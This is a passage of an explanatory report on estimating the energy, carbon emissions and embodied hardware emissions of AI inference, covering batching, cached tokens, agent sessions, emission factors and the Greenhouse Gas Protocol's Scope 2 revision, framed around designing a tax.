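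Dividing carbon emissions raises the same problem. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which a cloud provider reports 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a server with eight GPUs over three days. Electricity used above idle accounts for 58 kilograms, and a share of the emissions from making the hardware brings this to 63. The paper then spreads the remainder over the tokens served, giving more weight to busy hours because peaks determine how many machines a provider needs. The part for spare capacity ranges from 16 to 139 grams per million tokens, depending on the hour, compared with 72 under an even split. Cloud companies use cruder rules. Amazon allocates some emissions by revenue, and Google uses list prices. None of the ten specialist GPU providers surveyed gives customers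 figures for their own emissions.

Prompt caching raises the question of how to divide the energy of work that several requests reuse. Providers often store a processed prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. AI agents depend on this because they resend their whole history at every step. The median request from GitHub's Copilot coding agent has a prompt of 68,000 tokens, but the server has to process only about 5,000 of them anew, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). Treating the cached tokens as new multiplies the estimated energy of reading the prompt by 13.6.

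It is also wrong to count cached input tokens as using no energy, because the chip still reads their stored record for every token of the reply. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), this reading took 45% of the time of each reply pass for one model and 68% for another when the record held about 93,000 tokens, but 1% to 3% when it held about 1,000.

The provider must also assign the energy used for the original processing. If ten requests begin with the same instructions, which took 20 joules to process, it could assign all 20 to the first request or 2 to each. The Shapley value gives the equal split, but the provider cannot know how many requests will share the energy until it deletes the record. The StepSplit paper suggests finalizing the split at regular intervals, so a request that reuses a record from an earlier interval is assigned none of the energy used to create it.

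Training gives the widest range of per-request figures. Johnson cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Spread over a billion requests, that adds 1.3 Wh to each, more than five times the energy of Google's median prompt. Spread over 100 billion, it adds 0.013 Wh. If the developer also used the model to train a smaller one, requests to the smaller model arguably owe a share too. Google leaves training out of its per-request figure, and there is a good reason to do the same under an electricity tax. The meter at the training site has already recorded that energy, so adding it to each request would tax it twice.

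### What a per-use charge has to settle

The rule also determines who benefits from saving energy. Suppose Ben settles for a reply of 200 tokens instead of 400, which cuts the GPU's energy from 1,000 joules to 580. If every token counts the same, his share falls by only 60 joules, while Anna's falls by 360 although she did nothing. Under the Shapley value, Ben gets the whole saving of 420 joules. A charge meant to encourage shorter replies would therefore give him little incentive if every token counted the same.

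A charge per request or token would need a legal rule for each of these choices, including how to divide a batch, how to count a cached token and who pays for spare machines. The law could also require the shares to add up to the provider's total, as Wiesner and colleagues' method does for carbon. With a single tax rate, a poor rule would then shift the charge between customers without changing the amount collected. A tax on the site's electricity needs none of these rules, because the meter reading doesn't depend on how the provider divides the energy among requests.

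## Estimating closed models from outside, and why the figures disagree

Any rule for dividing a server's energy requires a meter reading, and for the most widely used models only the provider has one. Outsiders cannot run GPT or Claude on their own machines. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published figures comparing the energy use of its models by late September. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a model's energy use from its likely size, the speed of its replies or the behaviour of similar open models.

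### Model size and chip power

A basic estimate needs a server's power and the number of tokens it produces each second. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, all at Microsoft, use a formula that comes down to this:

energy per request (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × reply tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

Dividing the number of reply tokens by the speed gives the seconds of server time the reply takes. Multiplying by the power in kilowatts gives kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 gives watt-hours. The speed is the server's total across all the users it is handling, so the formula accounts for batching. The formula counts only reply tokens, because generating them uses most of the energy in an ordinary chat.

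A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, and the paper assumes an average of 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts. If the server produces 2,300 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.93 kilojoules. With a PUE of 1.2 to account for the building's overhead, that rises to 1.12 kilojoules, or 0.31 Wh. If the server produced only 230 tokens a second at the same power, the reply would use 3.1 Wh.

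The speed of 2,300 was chosen to reproduce the paper's median for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Oviedo and colleagues took their speeds from Nvidia's benchmarks of five open models and drew 10,000 random combinations of reply length, power and PUE. Half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. That range covers variation among requests and sites, but not the possibility that a closed model is much larger than the open ones or that real servers are less busy than Nvidia's.

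The median also leaves out idle capacity. To estimate a whole service, the researchers multiply by 1.31 for quiet hours, spare machines and networking, and they get 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day for a billion requests, or 0.7 Wh each. That is more than twice the median, mainly because long replies raise the mean. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in low figures, but its estimates for open models don't look unduly low. It estimates 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B, while two independent teams measured 0.21 Wh, probably for the GPUs alone.

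Another method estimates energy from the number of arithmetic operations. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) assume six operations per parameter for each token and 0.52 trillionths of a joule per operation on an H100. On those assumptions, the arithmetic for each reply token takes 0.22 joules in a model with 70 billion parameters. They then add the energy of moving data in and out of the chip's memory, using correction factors fitted to measurements.

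For a request with 500 prompt tokens and 500 reply tokens, the estimates differed from measured GPU energy by 5% to 27% for four open models. This is a weaker test than a comparison with independent measurements, because the researchers had used the same study to fit the factors. The method also gave the same estimate, 0.171 Wh, for a 70-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one. The measured figures were 0.179 and 0.233 Wh, so an estimate based on size alone missed a 30% difference.

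Providers of closed models usually keep the parameter count secret. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so an outsider has to guess both the total and the active number. EcoLogits, a free calculator, needs both numbers. The *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, used EcoLogits and covered only open models for this reason.

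### Response time

Anyone can time a reply, and if a busy chip draws roughly constant power, multiplying that power by the time should give the energy used. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *This Is Taking Too Long*, using two small models that the French company Mistral offers both as downloads and through its own service. They ran 100 prompts ten times on each of six kinds of Nvidia GPU, recording time and energy, then sent the same prompts to Mistral's service.

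For the larger model, with 12 billion parameters, the service's time per token was close to that of the newer GPUs. The researchers took this as a sign that Mistral uses similar chips. They used the timing only to choose a chip, then multiplied the number of tokens by the energy per token they had measured on that chip. This gave an estimate of 203 Wh for a run of about 174,000 tokens.

Mistral has published no meter reading for these runs, so nobody can check the result. The main difficulty is batch size. The local tests handled eight prompts at a time, and if Mistral handled 64 at the same speed, each would use much less energy. Spreading a model over several GPUs raises the energy per prompt, because total power rises even though replies arrive sooner. The local readings also imply an average of 585 watts for a card rated at 400. The researchers attribute the gap to auxiliary components,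 but it is large enough to raise doubts about what their software counted. *EnergyLens*, a study of energy use across different ways of running models, found that the fastest and the most energy-efficient settings differed in more than 20% of the configurations it tested.

### Similar open models

In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The company first tested more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs that varied the chips, how the model was spread across them, and the batch size. For each closed model, CLEER finds the open models whose observed performance is closest and uses their measured power curves to project a range for the closed model's energy per token.

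Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* includes the host server, idle capacity and cooling in its estimates, and gives every model the same number of tokens to process. Energy use for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models. Top-tier models, such as Anthropic's Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones, such as Haiku.

These comparisons are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. If CLEER assumes busier servers than a provider runs, the error affects all of that provider's models and partly cancels when a customer compares two of them. Matching by performance can still go wrong, because a provider can speed up a large model with more chips or smaller batches, which may make it resemble a smaller open model.

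Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so agreement with those figures can't also count as a test. This matters most for Google's Gemini models, which run on its own TPU chips. Outsiders have no accessible tool for measuring a TPU's energy, so CLEER starts from Google's published figure. Boris Gamazaychikov, Sustainable AI Group's chief executive, told Heatmap News that he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will prove it with data.

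### Published figures for one request

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that an average ChatGPT query used 2.9 Wh, which is the best-known early figure and is usually rounded to 3. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI put a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.3 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining how he got it. Jegham and colleagues (2025) estimated 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o from the speed of its replies. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) reported an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for a prompt to GPT-5.

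Few companies added to these disclosures in 2026. One was Berget AI, a small Swedish provider that runs open models. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) puts a typical request to Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, at about 4 Wh.

| Source | Date | Wh per request | Method | Request and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries | 2023 | 2.9 | Outside estimate | Average ChatGPT query, served without batching |
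| Epoch AI | 2025 | 0.3 | Assumed model size | GPT-4o, short prompt, 500 reply tokens |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 40 | Assumed model size | GPT-4o, prompt of about 100,000 tokens |
| Altman | 2025 | 0.34 | Company statement, no method | "Average" ChatGPT query, boundary not stated |
| Jegham and colleagues | 2025 | 0.42 | Response speed | GPT-4o, 300 reply tokens |
| Vahdat and Dean, for Google | August 2025 | 0.24 | Measurement | Median Gemini text prompt, including host, idle machines and overhead |
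| Estimate that Peters reported | 2025 | Up to 40 | Outside estimate | GPT-5, boundary not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues | September 2025 | 0.31 | Server power and speed | Large open models, 300 reply tokens, busy servers and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | September 2025 | 3.91 | Server power and speed | The same, with 5,000 reply tokens |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | July 2026 | 0.17 | Count of operations | Open model with 70 billion parameters, 500 reply tokens, GPU only |
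| Berget AI | October 2026 | About 4 | Provider's calculation | Kimi K3, 5,000 prompt and 387 reply tokens, with idle power |

Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares the figures from Altman, Google and Epoch AI and concludes that an ordinary chatbot answer takes about a third of a watt-hour. That estimate is well supported for short text chats in 2025, because Google's measurement, Epoch AI's arithmetic and Microsoft's simulation gave similar results by different methods. Altman's number adds little, since nobody knows what it includes.

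It is also unclear what Berget AI's figure covers. The company gives about 4 Wh for both Sweden and Texas, although it assumes hot places need much more cooling, so the figure apparently excludes cooling. Its carbon figure for Texas implies more than 8 Wh at the site's meter.

### Where the differences come from

The largest differences come from the task. Epoch AI used one method and one model for both of its figures in the table, and they differ more than 130-fold because one prompt is a sentence or two and the other is as long as a book. The estimate of up to 40 Wh for GPT-5 is compatible with Google's 0.24 Wh, because the first is an upper limit for one model and the second is a median for another. Oviedo and colleagues found that replies with about 15 times as many tokens, typical of models that reason at length, took 13 times as much energy. With a billion requests a day, if a tenth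 were this long, total daily energy use would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the long requests would account for about three-fifths of the new total.

Estimates also depend on how busy the server is assumed to be. Oviedo and colleagues say that estimates made without batching, or processing several requests together, overstate energy by 4 to 20 times. For the open model Mixtral 8x22B, the International Energy Agency's figure is about 1.25 Wh after adjustment to the same number format, compared with 0.06 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues.

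Estimates can differ widely even when the model is known, as they do for Kimi K3. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) assumed a server with eight of Nvidia's recent B300-generation chips, drawing 12.7 kilowatts and processing 48,000 tokens a second, with a PUE of 1.25. At 75% load, it would use 0.14 kWh per million tokens. Berget AI's figure for the same generation of chips is 4 Wh for 5,387 tokens, or about 0.74 kWh per million, which is five times as much. Part of the gap comes from the mix of tokens, because replies make up 7% of Berget AI's typical request and less than 1% of the tokens in Wickham's own use of the model. Berget AI also weights its figure by a typical day's traffic, and it measured an idle chip drawing 236 watts.

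Wickham's figure should be lower still. A server at 75% load uses about 10% more energy per token than a full one, as Wickham says, but the calculation adds the 10% to the server's power and also cuts its output by a quarter. This implies that the server draws more power at partial load than at full load. Correcting the error gives about 0.10 kWh per million tokens and widens the gap with Berget AI to a factor of seven.

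Energy estimates rise almost in proportion to the assumed size of the model. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh assumes that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, and if the model used twice as many for each token, the estimate would roughly double. Some people use price as a substitute for size. Wickham, for example, assumes that a model costing ten times as much per token uses ten times the energy. But in CLEER's comparisons, the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy about one time in five. Fowler and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, used between a quarter and a half as much energy as Kimi K3 on the same tasks, depending on the DeepSeek version, even though it cost nearly 15 times less per reply token.

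The boundary usually matters less than any of these, typically changing an estimate by a factor of two or so. Google's average PUE is 1.09, while CLEER's dashboard assumes 1.45, the average for American data centres. Using the higher value raises an estimate by a third. Going from accelerators alone to everything Google counts raised its figure by a factor of 1.7.

The 3 Wh figure was misleading because it relied on old data. Oviedo and colleagues attribute the fall in energy use since then to smaller models, better chips and better software for running them. Sustainable AI Group, however, found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Both findings can be true because a service can become much more efficient by sending ordinary questions to smaller models, even if each new top model uses as much energy as the last. Dividing every old figure by the same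 factor would therefore be wrong.

### Agentic sessions

The hardest case to estimate is an *agentic session*, in which a model works through many steps, running programs and reading their output. Nearly all the tokens in a session can be cached tokens, which the server reuses at each step. Oviedo and colleagues' formula omits cached tokens because it approximates an agent's energy from its reply tokens alone.

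Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, records the exact number of fresh, cached and reply tokens in each call to the model, so a user only has to estimate the energy per token of each kind. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a very long prompt and assumes that energy is proportional to Anthropic's prices. Reply tokens cost five times as much as fresh prompt tokens, and cached tokens cost a tenth as much, so Couch estimates about 390 Wh per million fresh prompt tokens, 1,950 per million reply tokens and 39 per million cached tokens. Couch's median session, with 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, came to an estimated 41 Wh.

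Couch calls these assumptions "pretty silly", since prices reflect business strategy as well as energy. The result also depends on the starting figure. Using Epoch AI's 2.5 Wh for a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have given about 200 Wh per million prompt tokens, half Couch's estimate.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, repeated the exercise on eight weeks of logs. The logs covered 1,138 typed prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. He estimated that this used 170 kWh in total (range 70 to 330), with a median of about 0.6 kWh per session (range 0.25 to 1.2).

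Hausfather's median session used nearly 15 times as much energy as Couch's, entirely because it used 17 times as many tokens. It ran to around ten million tokens and more than a hundred calls, including work by several agents at once. The estimated energy per million tokens was similar, at about 60 Wh for Hausfather and 69 Wh for Couch. Daily use also differed much less than use per session. Hausfather used 3.0 kWh on an average day and Couch used 1.3 kWh on a median one, so much of the difference between the sessions comes from how each person divided the work into sessions.

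The similar energy per token is weak evidence that either figure is right, because both estimates rely on the same assumption, based on Anthropic's prices, that a cached token uses a tenth of the energy of a fresh one. Hausfather's range comes from varying that fraction between 1% and 25%. The table below applies Couch's energy factors to a million tokens in roughly the same mix as Hausfather's logs.

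| Tokens | Number | Cached at 1% of fresh, Wh | Cached at 10%, Wh | Cached at 25%, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | 960,000 | 4 | 37 | 94 |
| New context, stored for reuse | 36,000 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Reply | 4,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29 | 63 | 119 |

The energy used per cached token has not been measured, and the value assumed for it can change the estimated total fourfold. A better measurement might not settle the total, because the chip rereads the stored conversation for each token of the reply. A call with 100,000 cached tokens therefore takes about ten readings to produce a ten-token command and about 1,000 to produce a 1,000-token explanation, but the log shows 100,000 cached tokens in both cases. A fixed amount of energy per cached token can be right only on average, for a particular pattern of work.

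Other estimates for agents differ in ways that heavier use can't explain. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives about 459 Wh for a session of 100,000 tokens with Claude Opus. That is 11 times the energy of Couch's session for a sixth of the tokens. The most likely explanation is that the 100,000 tokens are the length of the conversation, which the agent rereads many times, while Couch counts every rereading.

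Fowler and colleagues estimated the energy of more than 2,000 long tasks in fields such as finance, law and programming. Their totals average about 11 Wh per task for the open model that used the least energy and more than 800 Wh for the one that used the most. They counted only output tokens, so the true figures could be considerably higher for agents that read far more than they write.

The energy ratio between agents and chatbots also depends on whether it compares sessions or prompts. Sustainable AI Group found that a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. Hausfather reports that one prompt to an agent used about 600 times as much as one chat prompt. A chat session can contain several prompts, and one prompt to Hausfather's agent set off 12 calls on average.

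Such estimates can be checked only roughly against a company's total electricity use. Couch's figures come to 75.5 Wh per dollar of use at Anthropic's list prices. Applied to annual revenue of about $10 billion, that implies 85 megawatts for running models. Josh You of Epoch AI, who suggested the check, estimated that Anthropic used at least 80 megawatts for running models. But Wickham's 200 Wh per dollar would imply about 230 megawatts, which also fits within the company's total capacity of more than a gigawatt. The check therefore rules out only very large errors.

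Even the token counts can be wrong. Claude Code writes the same usage record on several lines of its log, so adding up every line overstates the tokens about 2.2-fold. Hausfather used Claude for the analysis, and it first doubled the total because the files existed in two copies. Hausfather noticed only because the numbers looked too high.

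## From electricity to carbon emissions

Turning an energy estimate into a carbon estimate means multiplying it by an *emission factor*, the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent counted for each kilowatt-hour. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases, such as methane, into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The formula that Elsworth and colleagues use for Google's Gemini comes down to this:

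emissions per request = energy × emission factor + emissions from hardware and other sources ÷ number of requests

Four kinds of emission factor are in use, and they can give very different results for the same electricity. Suppose a grid gets half its power from nuclear plants, which always run at full output, and half from gas-fired plants that emit 500 grams per kWh. A data centre on this grid uses as much electricity at night as by day. Its owner has bought the right to claim the output of a small solar farm that already existed, and over a year the farm generates exactly as much as the data centre uses.

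| Factor | Question it answers | Result, g per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | How much does this grid emit per kWh, on average? | 250 |
| Market-based | How much is left after crediting the clean power the company has bought? | 0 |
| Hourly matched | How much is left if a purchase counts only for electricity used in the hour the plant generated it? | 125 |
| Marginal | How much more did power stations emit because of this kWh? | 500 |

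The hourly figure is 125 because the solar farm covers the daytime use but none of the night-time use. The marginal figure is 500 because only the gas plants can raise their output, so they supply any extra kWh.

A corrective tax should equal the harm from one more unit of electricity, so it should be based on the marginal emissions factor. But the data centre's meter records how much electricity arrived, not what the power stations would have done if the data centre had used less.

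### Google's figure under two factors

Google reports that the grids supplying its data centres in 2024 emitted 345 grams per kWh on average, which is its location-based factor. It subtracts 251 grams for the clean power it bought, which leaves a market-based factor of 94 grams.

| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emission factor, g per kWh | 345 | 94 |
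| Emissions from 0.24 Wh of electricity, g | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| Other emissions, mostly from making hardware, g | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total, g | 0.093 | 0.033 |

Google's headline figure of 0.03 grams is the market-based total. Without the credit for clean power, it would be nearly three times as high. The emission factors behind both figures are annual averages across Google's data centres, so neither figure gives the emissions of a prompt answered in a particular place. A tax on individual sites would need local emission factors.

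The choice of factor also affects the trend. Elsworth and colleagues report that the electricity emissions of a median prompt fell 47-fold in a year, because energy use fell 33-fold and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so using it would make the drop 35-fold. Most of the improvement therefore holds under either method. Of the 41-gram fall in the market-based factor, 21 grams came from a lower grid average and 20 from larger purchases of clean power.

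### Whether to credit purchases of clean power

Companies buy clean power in two main ways. They can sign a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm, which often helps the developer borrow the money to build it. They can also buy certificates, each recording that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of clean electricity. Owners can sell certificates separately from the electricity, so a company can hold certificates from a plant that has no connection to its supply.

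The case for a credit is that it rewards companies that pay for clean power. If a tax used the location-based factor, a company that financed a new wind farm would owe the same tax per kilowatt-hour as a neighbour that had not. If the farm would not have been built without that financing, the company has reduced emissions, because the farm's output replaces power from gas or coal.

The case against a credit is that many purchases don't add any clean power. In the example above, the solar farm was already running, so buying its certificates changed who could claim the output but not how much gas the power stations burned. Wind and solar are now cheap enough that developers would build many new farms without income from certificates.

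This problem would be worse under a tax on AI alone. An AI company could buy the certificates from existing dams and solar farms, and its taxable emissions would fall to zero. On paper, the dirtier power would pass to shops and households, which wouldn't be taxed on it. The government would lose the revenue and emissions would stay the same. If every electricity customer paid the tax, more of them would compete for certificates, and the higher price would encourage developers to build more clean plants.

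A simpler solution is for the tax to use an emissions factor with no credit for clean-power purchases, and for a separate subsidy to reward new clean plants. An extra kWh does the same harm whether or not its buyer has also paid for a wind farm. A smaller credit, limited to new plants on the same grid, would be a reasonable compromise, but officials would still have to judge whether each plant would have been built anyway.

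### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The most widely used rules for these calculations come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of company reporting standards overseen by two nonprofit organisations. Its 2015 guidance on purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, requires companies to report a location-based total and, where they have information about their contracts, a market-based one. Under the guidance, purchases need only match consumption "as close as possible" in time. Companies generally match them over a year, so they can count solar power generated during the day against electricity they use at night.

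GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to tighten the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match clean power to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from a plant that could plausibly deliver electricity to where the company uses it, a condition called *deliverability*. Smaller organisations would be exempt from the hourly rule, and existing long-term contracts could keep their status. For electricity not covered by a purchase or a standard utility supply, companies would use the emission rate of power that nobody else had claimed or, if no such figure existed, a fossil-fuel rate. In the example, counting the night-time use at the gas plants' 500 grams would raise the data centre's average from 125 to 250 grams, the same as the location-based figure.

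The proposal had little support in a public consultation that ended in January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that, of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22% supported it and 70% gave it a low rating. Companies supplied almost half the ratings and would bear much of the cost, and only 12% of them supported it. However, about 60% of the other respondents also gave it a low rating. Nonprofits and academics split almost evenly, while 81% of data and software providers, some of which could sell hourly tracking, supported it. These figures show that the rule would be hard to adopt, but they are not evidence about its accuracy.

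Almost all the supporters said that hourly matching reflects how a grid works. Some also cited modelling by researchers at Princeton and TU Berlin, which found that matching clean power purchases by the hour can make those purchases more likely to reduce emissions. Opponents most often worried that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. In a letter, 48 companies, including Amazon and Apple, argued that it would slow the shift to clean energy (ESG Today, *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol that Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*). Mel Shank of the clothing company Patagonia told Insurance Journal (2026) that the proposal would have "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy." A few critics thought the rule was too weak because it would still let companies count old plants.

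The 2015 rules remained in force in late 2026. In a July straw poll of the Protocol's standards board, a supermajority favoured developing two separate market-based measures, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would require purchases to match electricity use in time and place and come from additional plants, and the other would keep annual matching and loose geographic limits. The Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) schedules a consultation on the merged standard for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028.

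The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now (Trellis, *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*). But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks clean power by the hour, using certificates that record when a plant generated it (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

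How much the proposal would raise a company's reported emissions depends on which clean power it buys. *GHG Scope 2 changes* (2026), from the clean-energy buyers' trade group CEBA, describes an analysis, co-written by the clean-energy tracking company Flexidao, of four types of buyer. The analysis found that most companies would be able to count less of the clean power they buy, even if their electricity use stayed the same, because their existing purchases would fail the tests of time and place. The effect would be largest for a company that relies on solar certificates from a distant grid, while one that buys round-the-clock nuclear power near its data centres might see almost no change.

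A tax law that referred to "market-based emissions" without defining the term would therefore rest on a definition that may change in 2028, after a process in which the taxed companies have a say. Lawmakers could write their own definition instead. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that the American tax credit for clean hydrogen and the European Union's hydrogen rules already include hourly matching.

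### Marginal emissions

A corrective tax needs the marginal factor, which is the emissions that one more kWh adds. Even a perfect hourly matching system would not produce this factor, because it only divides up the emissions that occurred. The table below gives the average and marginal factors for the same kWh in two invented regions, where gas plants emit 500 grams per kWh and coal plants 1,000.

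| Region and hour | Supply | Average factor, g per kWh | Source of an extra kWh | Marginal factor, g per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro region, noon | 90% hydro, 10% gas | 50 | Gas, because the rivers limit the dams' output | 500 |
| Coal region, noon | 40% coal, 60% wind and solar | 400 | Solar panels that the grid operator had switched off | 0 |
| Coal region, midnight | 80% coal, 20% wind | 800 | Coal | 1,000 |

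At noon the coal region has more solar power than it can use, because its coal plants are already at their minimum output and cannot shut down for just a few hours. Suppose a company can run a batch of AI work that needs 1,000 kWh in either region at noon. Choosing the hydro region raises emissions from zero to 500 kilograms, but by the average factors it cuts them from 400 kilograms to 50. A tax based on averages would therefore reward the choice that emits more. Running the work in the coal region at midnight instead of noon adds 1,000 kilograms, but by the average factors it adds only 400.

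Estimating a marginal factor means comparing the real grid with the same grid without the extra demand. One method measures how emissions changed in the past when demand rose or fell. Another simulates which power station the grid operator would have turned up next, usually the cheapest one with capacity to spare. Both describe the short run, in which the set of power stations is fixed. A data centre that runs for 15 years also affects which power stations companies build, so a long-run estimate also requires predicting investment.

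Such models can give very different figures. In the hydro region, a short-run model gives 500 grams because a gas plant supplies the extra kWh. A long-run model gives a figure close to zero if it assumes that the utility will build wind farms to serve the new data centre, with enough storage for calm days, and 250 grams if it assumes that half the new supply will come from gas. Meter readings cannot show which figure is right, because nobody can observe the same grid without the data centre. Policy adds more uncertainty, because where the law caps power stations' total emissions, burning the extra gas may use up permits that another plant would have used, so total emissions may barely rise.

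The short-run figure suits decisions about when to run work that can wait, such as processing a backlog of documents overnight. The long-run figure is better for a tax on a new data centre, whose demand will last for years. A law could require officials to publish a marginal factor for each region and hour, but companies with large tax bills would have reason to hire their own modellers and contest it. The average factor is easier to defend in court because officials can calculate it from the fuel burned and the electricity generated, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten, as it is in the hydro region.

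The Greenhouse Gas Protocol calls estimates of this kind *consequential* and treats them separately. It consulted on them alongside the Scope 2 proposal and is considering a separate statement in which companies would report the effects of their actions. Until the new standard appears, it advises companies that report these effects not to subtract them from their own emissions. Gavin McCormick, who runs WattTime, a nonprofit that produces marginal emissions data, told Trellis that this approach could be cheaper than hourly matching and have more impact. WattTime has an interest in wider use of such data, but the approach does at least try to estimate the emissions that an activity causes, which is what a corrective tax would be based on.

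### Emissions from making the hardware

The last part of the formula mostly covers *embodied emissions*, those from making the chips, servers and buildings. Analysts usually spread a server's embodied emissions over its expected life and divide each day's share among the requests it handles that day. Suppose making a server causes 6 tonnes of emissions, and the server lasts six years and answers 550,000 prompts a day. Each day's share is 2.7 kilograms, or 0.005 grams per prompt. If the owner replaces the server after four years, the figure rises to 0.0075 grams per prompt. If the server also handles only half as many prompts, it rises to 0.015 grams.

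Elsworth and colleagues count the accelerators and the host's processor and memory but leave out the building. Their figure of 0.010 grams, which also includes a small amount from fuel that Google burns itself, is about 30% of the market-based total but only 11% of the location-based one. The hardware's emissions are the same in both totals, but their share is larger in the market-based one because its figure for electricity emissions is lower.

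Hardware accounts for a larger share of company totals. NewClimate Institute (2026), a climate research group, estimates that about half of big technology companies' emissions come from manufacturing by their suppliers, mainly of semiconductors. The share is larger partly because, under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company counts all of a chip's manufacturing emissions in the year it buys the chip, so totals rise quickly during a building boom. NewClimate Institute also criticises big technology companies for using market-based accounting for their suppliers' emissions, although current rules require location-based figures. With market-based accounting, a prompt's reported embodied emissions could fall if Google's chip suppliers bought certificates for old solar farms, even if nothing changed at the factory.

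Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, fit poorly into a corrective tax on each request. They occur before a server handles its first prompt, and another prompt on an existing server does not add to them. Heavy use eventually leads companies to buy more chips, which causes more manufacturing emissions, but a charge when the factory burns fuel or when a country imports the chip would target those emissions more directly. Adding a share to each request as well would tax them twice.

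Mistral did a broader life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in 2025, counting the making of equipment as well as its use. It worked with ADEME, the French environment agency, and the consulting firm Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues cite its result of 1.14 grams for a typical 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, which is about 35 times Google's market-based figure and 12 times the location-based one.

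The comparison is weak evidence that Google's service is cleaner. The model that answered Google's median prompt may be much smaller than Mistral Large 2. Mistral's emissions figure also isn't enough to work out its energy use, which depends on the grid. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at Google's location-based factor, the reply would have used 3.3 Wh. On a largely nuclear grid emitting 50 grams per kWh, it would have used 23 Wh. Both estimates would be lower if some of the emissions came from making hardware. Mistral calls the figure a "marginal" impact, meaning the emissions of one additional reply, not the marginal factor of the grid.

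### Gas burned on site

Some data centres generate their own electricity from gas. This is called *behind-the-meter* power because it does not pass through the utility's meter. Sustainable AI Group uses it as the default for its CLEER estimates, assuming 640 grams per kWh and a PUE of 1.45. Large, efficient gas power stations emit around 400 grams per kWh, so the group is probably assuming smaller turbines that waste more heat.

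On these assumptions, Google's median prompt would cause about 0.20 grams of emissions from electricity. That is two and a half times the location-based figure and nine times the market-based one. Users of the dashboard can change the default, which is a poor guide to most AI use because many data centres buy their power from the grid. But the comparison shows how much emissions from the same computing can vary with the power supply.

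On-site gas is also the easiest case to measure. If a gas plant supplies the whole site, each extra kWh comes from that plant, so the marginal factor is close to the plant's own emission rate. A gas meter and the carbon content of the fuel give the total carbon dioxide, but not the methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Clean-power certificates do not affect the result if the company owns the plant, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol then counts the plant's emissions as direct, not as emissions from purchased electricity. A tax on the fuel would cover these emissions, but a tax based on the utility's electricity meter would miss them.

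## Counting water

Water use can be estimated from energy use in much the same way as carbon emissions can. Published estimates of the water used for one AI reply range from about a quarter of a millilitre to 50 millilitres. Most of that range comes from differences in the amount of energy assumed and in which water is counted.

### Withdrawal, consumption and WUE

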